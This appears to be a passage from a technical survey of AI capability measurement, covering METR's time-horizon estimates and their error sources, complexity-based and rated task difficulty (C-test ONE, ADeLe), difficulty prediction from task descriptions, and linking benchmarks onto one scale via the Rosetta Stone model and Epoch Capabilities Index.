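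Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on held-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve did, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these agents' new horizons fell outside METR's original intervals. The correction matters less for current agents, whose horizons lie far above the flat region.

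The data also confirm that repeated attempts at a task carry limited information. In 83% of the sets of attempts, either all attempts succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They found that the abilities α from their IRT model, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published horizons and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the suite. It could flatten or steepen again, which is a particular concern now that METR has added much longer tasks.

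### Errors in the human times

Human times are noisy even when human time is the right measure. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably in that group because their times are too high, which raises the horizons of the strongest agents. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

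ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the horizons and doubling times, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on ratios. If every human time is too long by the same factor k, every horizon is also too long by k. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the trend line up by log k and leaves its slope unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose stronger people attempted the harder tasks, so that each true doubling of task length appeared as a factor of only 1.8. Since log₂ 1.8 is 0.85, the horizon would seem to grow 15% more slowly than it did. ErnestScribbler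 says METR's public data are not enough to test for this bias.

Such an error may have occurred with SWE-benchVerified. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long a task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. Judging by how long METR's contractors took, the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks the most. This lowers the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes growth look faster.

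### Whose time, and what kind of work

Even an accurate time depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix real problems in one of METR's code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR says that its horizons describe the work of a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

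A second criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they rarely involve other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. This supports the estimated growth rate of the time horizon more than its estimated length. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

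The November 2026 update addresses this criticism more directly with tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks show a weakness that automatically scored tasks can't, however long they are.

METR also found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but with horizons at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The method works poorly in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time hardly predicted success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When human time hardly predicts success, the fitted curve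 is nearly flat, and its 50% point is a poor measure of what an agent can do.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted a joint scale into time horizons to get the benchmark-based figures, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff take, that could explain another part, since the contractor comparison suggests that a factor of 5 to 18 would be unsurprising. The rest could reflect messier work, and it is too large to ignore when using a benchmark horizon to predict what an agent will do in a workplace.

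## Fitting success curves against rated or computed difficulty

METR's time horizons keep their meaning when the set of agents changes, because METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it. But timing people is expensive, and in some domains their working time hardly predicts success. Researchers have tried three other ways to set a task's difficulty without testing agents on it: computing it from the task's structure, rating it against written guidelines, and predicting it from the task's description. Any of these can give a definite difficulty to a task that no agent has solved, whereas IRT puts all such tasks at the same maximum.

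A difficulty measure is useful only if an agent's success rate falls steadily as difficulty rises. Otherwise the agent's curve has no clear 50% point, and the ability an evaluator reads from it means little.

### Difficulty computed from complexity

The C-test is a set of letter-series problems that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. An item's difficulty depends on the shortest program that produces its sequence in a very simple programming language. The test leaves out ambiguous items, such as "a, b, b, c, c", which could continue with "c" if the nth letter appears n times, or with "d" if every letter after the first appears twice.

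A simple programming language knows nothing about the world. It needs a long program to list the kings and queens of England, although anyone who has learned the list can continue it easily. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, therefore replaced the programming language with a small language model, which serves as the reference model for measuring difficulty. The items of the new test, C-test ONE, are sequences of words, numbers or letters, and their difficulty is the smallest value, over all the hints tried, of

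−log₂ P(hint) + log₂(tokens)

P(hint) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint's wording, given the start of the sequence. The second term counts the tokens (pieces of text) that the model writes before it has continued the sequence correctly. Both terms are in bits. A hint with a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits, and an empty hint adds none. The formula comes from Leonid Levin's analysis of exhaustive search, in which each extra bit doubles the time needed to find the answer.

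Hernández-Orallo built and gave the test in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 rules and followed each one several times. The runs agreed for 107 of them.
2. The same model looked for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. Showing more terms ruled out all the comparably simple rivals for 71 items.
3. The reference model, Qwen3-14B, tried to continue each sequence with various hints. It succeeded on 51 items, and the cheapest successful hint set the difficulty.
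4. Twelve language models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash itself, saw only the visible terms. Each had three attempts to give the next five terms, and all five had to be right.

One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Its 13 visible terms include only four of the five tastes. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it reached the right answer after 1,184 tokens. The hint contributes 31.6 bits and the tokens add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. The twelve models got it right in 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common mistake was also going back to "sweet".

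Across all 51 items, success fell as difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Average success, all twelve models | Average success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between computed difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A much simpler measure, the number of characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it, had a correlation of −0.68. Among the harder items, computed difficulty had a correlation of −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, compared with −0.31 for rule length.

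Refusals could have produced part of the decline, because the items that Anthropic's models refused at least once were mostly hard. Hernández-Orallo switched to versions that pass refused requests to another model. Excluding the answers still missing from these versions didn't change the correlation.

He then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results and defined its ability as the difficulty at which the curve predicts 50% success. The fit includes 102 invented successes at zero bits to make every curve start near 100%, but removing them moved each ability by at most 6 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ability, about 160 bits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 87. The 73-bit gap describes the difficulty of the items each model can solve. An exhaustive search would take about 10²² times as long at the higher difficulty, but neither model works that way, so the gap doesn't measure their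 effort. For ten of the models, ability correlated at 0.87 with Epoch AI's joint scale, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks.

Five of the items went unsolved by every model in every attempt. IRT would give all five the same difficulty, but C-test ONE rates them from 192 to 303 bits. Nobody can check that order until a model solves some of them.

### When success doesn't fall steadily

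Two of the ten items with the highest computed difficulty were fairly easy for strong models. At 237 and 242 bits, they were items that nearly every model should have failed, yet the six strongest models solved them in 78% and 61% of attempts. Qwen3-14B apparently couldn't recall the lists behind the sequences, such as the chess pieces, so the hints had to spell them out. The computed difficulty is an upper bound, because an untried hint might take fewer bits.

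Conversely, an item could in principle be assigned a low difficulty even though no agent could solve it. For example, a rule based on a cryptographic code can be short and quick to follow but impossible to work out from the terms. Hernández-Orallo argues that this battery contains no such items because the reference model can't calculate these codes.

The choice of reference model makes a larger difference. The table compares three reference models. Its last column gives the midpoint between the difficulties at which GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve crosses two thirds and one third.

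| Reference model | Items kept | Correlation with success | Hardest item | Ability of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits | about 160 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits | about 150 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits | about 240 bits |

On the Phi-4-reasoning scale, success stayed roughly level until the hardest group of items, where it dropped. On the Qwen3-8B scale, the ten larger models did worse as difficulty rose but improved again in the two hardest groups, and the strongest never fell below 80%. Their 50% points therefore lie beyond the hardest item, and the ability of about 240 bits is an extrapolation. The twelve models still ranked almost identically on all three scales, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the ability estimates in bits.

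An uneven curve can also make the 50% point ambiguous. An agent with success rates of 90%, 40%, 60% and 20% in four successive bands crosses 50% three times. A fitted logistic curve crosses it only once and hides this ambiguity, so evaluators should plot the raw rates beside the curve.

Comparing agents helps find the cause. If most of them improve at the same point, as they did with Qwen3-8B, the difficulties are probably wrong there, or the band has too few items. If only one agent improves, the cause is more likely the agent itself, as with the calculator that multiplies only even numbers.

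### Rated demands

Computed complexity gives each item a single number, but an item can be hard for several reasons. Researchers first separated these reasons in Animal-AI, a virtual arena where agents search for food in tasks based on experiments with animals. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), John Burden, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues introduced measurement layouts, which are statistical models of how a task's features and an agent's abilities combine to produce success or failure. They used these models to infer ability profiles for 68 entrants in an Animal-AI competition.

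If an agent fails to reach a small piece of food behind a wall, it may not have seen the food or may not have found a way around the wall. Its results in arenas with larger food or no wall help to distinguish these explanations. A measurement layout therefore needs results from only one agent, but an expert has to design the layout and describe the features of every task.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind PSN-IRT, used a language model for most of that work. Their battery, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales.

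| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and search, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, social sciences and humanities |
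| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the item is, how much work it involves |

The last of these scales rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete an item, so it resembles METR's measure of difficulty. A separate rating records how hard the item is to guess.

Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can meet a demand of level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The scales thus refer to people and don't depend on the tested agents. Nobody has yet calibrated them against human results, which weakens the claim that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2.

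OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the items, using a description of each level with three example items. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three people on each item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. In the version published in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), agreement between GPT-4o and the settled ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 counts as good. The human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 items on one scale. At that speed, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole battery.

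### Agent curves and demand profiles

To draw an agent curve for one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale. They drop any item rated higher on another scale, so that a failure on a level 3 item isn't due to a level 5 demand elsewhere. They then fit a logistic curve and estimate ability from the area under it. This estimate usually matches the level at which the curve crosses 50% success. For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 items remained on the natural science scale, and its estimated ability was 4.3.

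The model solved 62% of these items. If someone added 500 copies of each level 5 item, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and the ability estimate of 4.3 would stay the same. The results of other models don't affect the estimate either.

An evaluator who measures a separate ability on each scale can also explain failures. An agent with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. The same comparison works for whole benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where the grade-school problems typically demand level 2. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where the olympiad-style problems demand about level 4 and sometimes level 5.

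Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks test what their developers say they test. To pass, a benchmark had to place varied and reasonably high demands on the abilities it was meant to measure and low demands on all others. None of the 20 passed. For example, the questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required.

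The fitted curves are weak evidence for the reported steady increase in failures with demand. Each fit includes an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight, so the curve has to fall even if the real success rates are flat. Success may also fall because the filtering lets other demands rise at the same time. An item at level 2 can't demand more than 2 on any other scale, but an item at level 5 can demand 5 on all of them. A stricter test would hold the other ratings constant while one increases.

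The curves for attention and for knowing what one knows drop steeply, while those for social science knowledge are the flattest. On a flat curve, moving from level 2 to level 4 barely changes the chance of success, so small errors in the results can move the 50% point a long way. The battery contains few good items at level 5 or above, so ability estimates above 5 are extrapolations. None of the 15 models in the study is newer than early 2025, and current models would probably exceed the top level on many scales.

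### Predicting success on new tasks

Predictions on unseen items are a better test of the ratings. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from an item's ratings. The average AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of training.

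A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the item's text did about as well on familiar tasks as the random forest that used the ratings. It reached 0.79 on new tasks, and its performance fell much further than the random forest's on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop, not counting the work of producing the ratings.

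These results show that the ratings contain information about difficulty that carries over to new tasks. They don't show that success falls steadily along each scale, because a random forest can use any pattern, including one where success rises with demand.

GPT-4o was both the rater and the most predictable of the 15 models. Its own ratings can't fully explain this, since it was also the most predictable under the two methods that didn't use them. Item selection may have contributed, because Zhou and colleagues removed the roughly 12% of items on which two automatic graders didn't clearly agree whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Predictions were similarly accurate when they used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead.

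In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied the method to jobs. They rated benchmark items from 0 to 5 on their own set of 18 capabilities, including memory, planning and social skills, and estimated profiles for six AI systems. Most employers don't have the large set of recorded tasks needed to rate real work in the same way, so 410 employees in six occupational fields instead said how important each capability was for their activities.

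The AI systems varied more across capabilities than across model families, and most activities relied on a similar core of capabilities. The resulting suitability scores average an agent's capabilities, with more weight on the important ones, but they don't account for the level each job requires. Working memory may be essential to two jobs, one at level 2 and the other at level 5, and an agent with an ability of 3 would be suited only to the first. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't test whether an agent meets a required level, and recommend using them to choose which tasks to pilot.

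### Difficulty predicted from the task description

For agents with scaffolds, even one attempt at a task can be expensive. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it. They collected results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and estimated each task's difficulty with the Rasch model. They then trained a regression to predict how hard each task was compared with others in its benchmark.

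The regression used the length of the task description, its structure, and a numerical summary of an outline solution written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also used entropy, which measures how uncertain five small language models were about each next word of that outline. By the paper's estimate, this method takes about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, while running ten agents on each task takes about 100 million.

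This method still derives difficulty from agents' results. Once the regression is trained, though, it assigns a difficulty to a new task without any agent attempting it, and later agents' results can't change that value.

The predictions were modestly accurate. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.40 on benchmarks that also supplied training tasks and 0.23 on benchmarks that did not. Predictions from length alone had a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases. In a variant of the analysis, the regression correctly ordered 68% of task pairs from benchmarks used in training and 60% of pairs from new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

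Krsteski and Meyer also show why AUC can make such predictions look better than they are. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.72, because more capable agents account for more of the successes. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.81, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Ge and colleagues had used AUC to evaluate their difficulty predictions on coding tasks. This problem affects the ADeLe predictions less, since each random forest covers only one model, but differences between benchmarks can still raise their AUC.

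Krsteski and Meyer didn't plot agent curves against predicted difficulty, but the correlations indicate how flat such curves would be. The table assumes that difficulties are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two units on the Rasch scale, and that the agent has a 50% chance of success on a task of average difficulty.

| Source of the difficulty | Success on tasks one standard deviation easier | Success on tasks one standard deviation harder |
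|---|---|---|
| The tasks' actual difficulties | 88% | 12% |
| Prediction with a correlation of 0.40 | 63% | 37% |
| Prediction with a correlation of 0.23 | 57% | 43% |

Success still falls steadily in all three rows, but the flat curves make the agent look erratic when the cause is inaccurate predictions. The flat curves also exaggerate differences in ability. With a correlation of 0.40, an agent whose true 50% point is one standard deviation above the average would appear to reach 50% at 2.5 standard deviations. Errors in rated or computed difficulties have the same effect, so evaluators can't compare slopes or 50% points across scales without knowing how accurate each scale is.

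The gap between predicted and observed difficulty might help to find faulty tasks. A task that is much harder than predicted may have an incomplete description, and one that is much easier may have appeared in the training data. Krsteski and Meyer give one example of each from SWE-bench Verified, both of which OpenAI had already flagged in an audit. Agents solved the first task 9% of the time and the second 72%. But the regression predicted the same difficulty for both, 0.05 standard deviations above the average, so the success rates alone would have been enough to identify them.

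## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Working times, ratings and computed complexity can all place tasks from different benchmarks on one scale, but few published results include any of them. Usually the only public figure is a model's average score on each benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which these averages are no longer informative. Evaluators then switch to harder benchmarks, so an older model and a newer one may have none in common.

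Even a shared benchmark may not distinguish two models if it is much too hard or too easy for both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both do very well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense about ambiguous sentences. Comparing models over a long period therefore requires benchmarks at several levels of difficulty and a way to put their scores on one scale.

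### Linking through shared models

When a model has been tested on two benchmarks, its scores are evidence of how much harder one is than the other. If model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model B only on a new one, and model C on both, then C's scores provide this evidence.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 40% |
| C | 95% | 30% |

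If scores on both benchmarks follow the Rasch formula, the log-odds of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), equal ability minus difficulty. C's log-odds are 2.94 on the old benchmark and −0.85 on the new one. C's ability is the same in both cases, so the new benchmark must be 3.79 units harder. A's ability is 2.20 units above the old benchmark's difficulty. B's is 0.41 below the new benchmark's difficulty, and therefore 3.39 above the old one's. B is about 1.2 units more able than A, and would probably score about 97% on the old benchmark.

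This comparison depends entirely on C. If C had scored 97% on the old benchmark instead of 95%, B's lead over A would have grown from 1.2 to 1.7 units. If C's developer had trained it on material similar to the old benchmark, the new one would look harder and B more capable than they are. Using many shared models reduces the effect of any one. Errors also build up when the oldest and newest benchmarks are linked only through several others. Four links, each with an independent error of 0.3, give a total error of about 0.6.

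### When results are missing unevenly

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* simulates how badly rankings can go wrong when an evaluator skips the linking and averages whatever scores each model has. With complete results, averages and IRT both recover the true ranking. In the other three settings, about a third or more of the results are missing. The last two columns show the rank correlation with the true order.

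| Simulated setting | Results present | Range of difficulties | Averages | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on language tests | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in hospitals | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars in traffic conditions | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products against attacks | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the last setting, a weak security product faced only easy attacks, while the best one faced mostly hard ones. Averaging ranked the second-best product fifth and the third-best first.

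The pattern of missing results distorts averages more than their number does. If the gaps were unrelated to difficulty, averages would be noisier but not systematically wrong. The simulation deliberately gives some weak systems easy tests and some strong ones hard tests, so 0.809 comes from an unfavourable case rather than a typical leaderboard. AI results have a similar pattern, though, because developers tend to test new models on new, harder benchmarks.

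The 2PL's near-perfect results are also a best case, since the 2PL itself generated the data and each cell summarised 200 to 1,000 attempts. The simulation guaranteed some overlap by giving each system at least two items and each item at least three systems. Without enough overlap, IRT cannot link the results.

### The Rosetta Stone formula

Ho and colleagues use the 2PL for linking, but with whole benchmarks in place of items:

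score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability (its "capability"), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula needs only average scores, so it also works for benchmarks whose developers never published a result for each item.

The data came from Epoch AI's collection of results, mostly from 2023 onwards, and included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs therefore had no score. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. Other scores came from outside sources, often with different scaffolds for different models. When a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They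 also left out agents built for a single benchmark, because these provide few links between benchmarks.

The fit has four steps:

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the formula to predict all 1,324 scores.
3. Add up the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for large parameter values.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce this total, and repeat until it stops falling.

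The penalty, called L2 regularisation, has a strength of 0.1. It helps keep the estimates finite when, for example, every model fails a benchmark. The whole procedure usually runs in seconds.

As in any 2PL model, the scores don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Ho and colleagues set both by fixing the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. This leaves 253 free parameters: 179 abilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

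The choice also makes a prediction easy to calculate. The fit gives the first version of GPT-4 an ability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / (1 + 0.20) = 0.83

or 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%. The two models are more than a unit apart, but WinoGrande separates them by only 10 points because both are far above its difficulty. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4, their predicted scores would be 17% and 93%.

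Predictions like these are typically off by about 10 percentage points, based on a mean squared error of 0.0098 in a test on scores left out of the fit. An actual WinoGrande score of 75% or 90% for GPT-4 would not be surprising.

The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but Ho and colleagues note that guessing can raise the lower limit and errors in a benchmark can lower the upper one.

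### Why benchmark curves differ in slope

An item's slope is its discrimination, but a benchmark's slope has an additional source, because the benchmark curve is the average of the item curves:

expected score = (1/n) Σ σ(a(θ − b))

where n is the number of items and the sum runs over all of them. If all the items have the same difficulty, the benchmark curve is as steep as the item curves. If their difficulties differ, the item curves rise at different abilities, and the average rises more gradually.

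The table shows this for three hypothetical benchmarks. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the difficulties are centred on 0. The last column gives the slope α of a logistic curve that rises from 20% to 80% over the same distance as the benchmark's curve.

| Item difficulties | Score at θ = 1 | Score at θ = 3 | Ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | Matching slope α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
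| All 0 | 73% | 95% | 2.8 units | 1.00 |
| Spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 65% | 88% | 4.3 units | 0.64 |
| Spread evenly from −6 to 6 | 58% | 75% | 7.4 units | 0.38 |

A shallow benchmark curve can come from good items that cover a wide range of difficulty. Vague questions or faulty scoring can produce the same shallow curve by flattening the individual item curves. An evaluator can't distinguish these causes from average scores, and so should look at item-level results before treating a low α as a defect.

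Ho and colleagues fit a logistic curve to every benchmark, which suits some mixtures of items better than others. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have a difficulty of −3 and the other half 3. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the expected score rises only from 45% to 55%. It then rises another 20 points as ability goes from 1 to 3. A logistic curve can't have a flat stretch in the middle, so it would fit many models' scores on this benchmark poorly.

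Sun and colleagues consider a worse case, where a model improves only on tasks within such a gap. They prove that if the improvement covers a range no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, an evaluator may be unable to detect it, however often the model repeats the benchmark. Their method, BenchFill, rewrites items to fall in the gaps. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21–39%. A joint scale can also help, since one benchmark may have items where another has none, but only if both benchmarks measure the same ability.

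### How far the estimates depend on the data

Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Suppose models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 1% and 3% on a new benchmark. The only logistic curve through both points has a difficulty of 4.1. If the second model had scored 2% instead, the difficulty would be 5.3, a change larger than the gap in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

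A second weakness is that every benchmark score counts as one observation, whether it summarises a hundred questions or, like MMLU, about 16,000. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore doubles its weight, even though the models' answers haven't changed. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 1.8 on one benchmark and 2.4 on another. Weighting them equally gives 2.1, but splitting the second benchmark raises the estimate to 2.2. Fitting individual items instead of benchmark scores would avoid this, and Ho and colleagues recommend doing so when enough data exist. For now, the estimates depend partly on how developers divide questions into benchmarks, and on a collection of benchmarks that leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

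They tested several of their other choices by changing them and refitting.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Require fewer benchmarks per model | Similar abilities overall, but more outliers |
| Fix the scale with a different benchmark | Very small changes in most estimates |
| Drop benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median yearly gain of the best models 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 originally (95% range 0.43–0.64) |
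| Replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Almost equally good predictions (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864) |

In principle, changing the benchmark that fixes the scale only relabels the numbers. But here it can alter the fit slightly, because the penalty for large values depends on the size of the unit.

The last check gives more reason to trust the predictions than the spacing of abilities. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve makes the step from 90% to 99% worth 2.4 units, slightly more than the step from 50% to 90%. A straight line makes it worth less than a quarter of the step from 50% to 90%. If both curves fit the data about equally well, which distances on the scale count as equal depends partly on the chosen formula.

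Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers optimise their models for particular benchmarks. They compared two groups of recent benchmarks: nine on which at least one leading developer had published its own results, and ten on which none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of the best models' average yearly gain. Dividing the benchmarks at random often produced differences as large, so the result wasn't statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, though, a real effect of this size would be hard to detect.

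All these checks reuse the same scores, so they can't reveal a bias that affects most of those scores, such as developers choosing favourable prompts and scaffolds for their own models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also keeps older ones such as GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande to extend the scale back to weaker models, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. It leaves out benchmarks that rate models by how often they beat each other, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

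Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this. To counter it, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards that publish results whatever the outcome. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would make those models look closer in capability to proprietary ones than they are.

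Two models fix the ECI's zero and unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always has a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so for any other model

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the fitted abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. As with any fitted ability, the numbers have no meaning by themselves. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again.

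Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrate what slopes mean on this scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the current name for Chollet's original puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

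ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it saturates sooner. WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

By November 2026, Epoch AI had replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. The original paper drew its error bars by moving one ability until the fit's total error rose by 5%, which doesn't give a probability for any range of values. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The Bayesian version uses MCMC to draw thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is its average over these draws, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, an evaluator can count the draws in which one is ahead.

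The intervals describe each model's position relative to the two anchors, whose scores are fixed and so have no uncertainty. Uncertainty about the anchors' abilities therefore appears in the other models' intervals. Suppose a model's fitted ability is twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as GPT-5's is, which gives it an ECI of 170. In a draw where the gap between the anchors is 10% wider and the model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unchanged, its ECI falls to 166. The effect grows with distance beyond the anchors, where the newest models are.

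The Bayesian fit also replaces the assumption of equal errors at every score. Each benchmark has its own noise level s, and the typical deviation from a predicted score μ is

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

With s = 0.1, a model's score typically differs from its predicted score by 10 percentage points when the prediction is 50%, and by 4.4 points when it is 95%.

This affects how precisely a high score measures ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, uses a simpler model in which the noise is the same at every score. It estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty in ability is the noise in the score divided by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ). The curve is 5.3 times steeper at 50% than at 95% (0.5 × 0.5 versus 0.95 × 0.05), so the uncertainty is 5.3 times larger at 95%.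 Under Epoch AI's assumption of shrinking noise, it is only 2.3 times larger.

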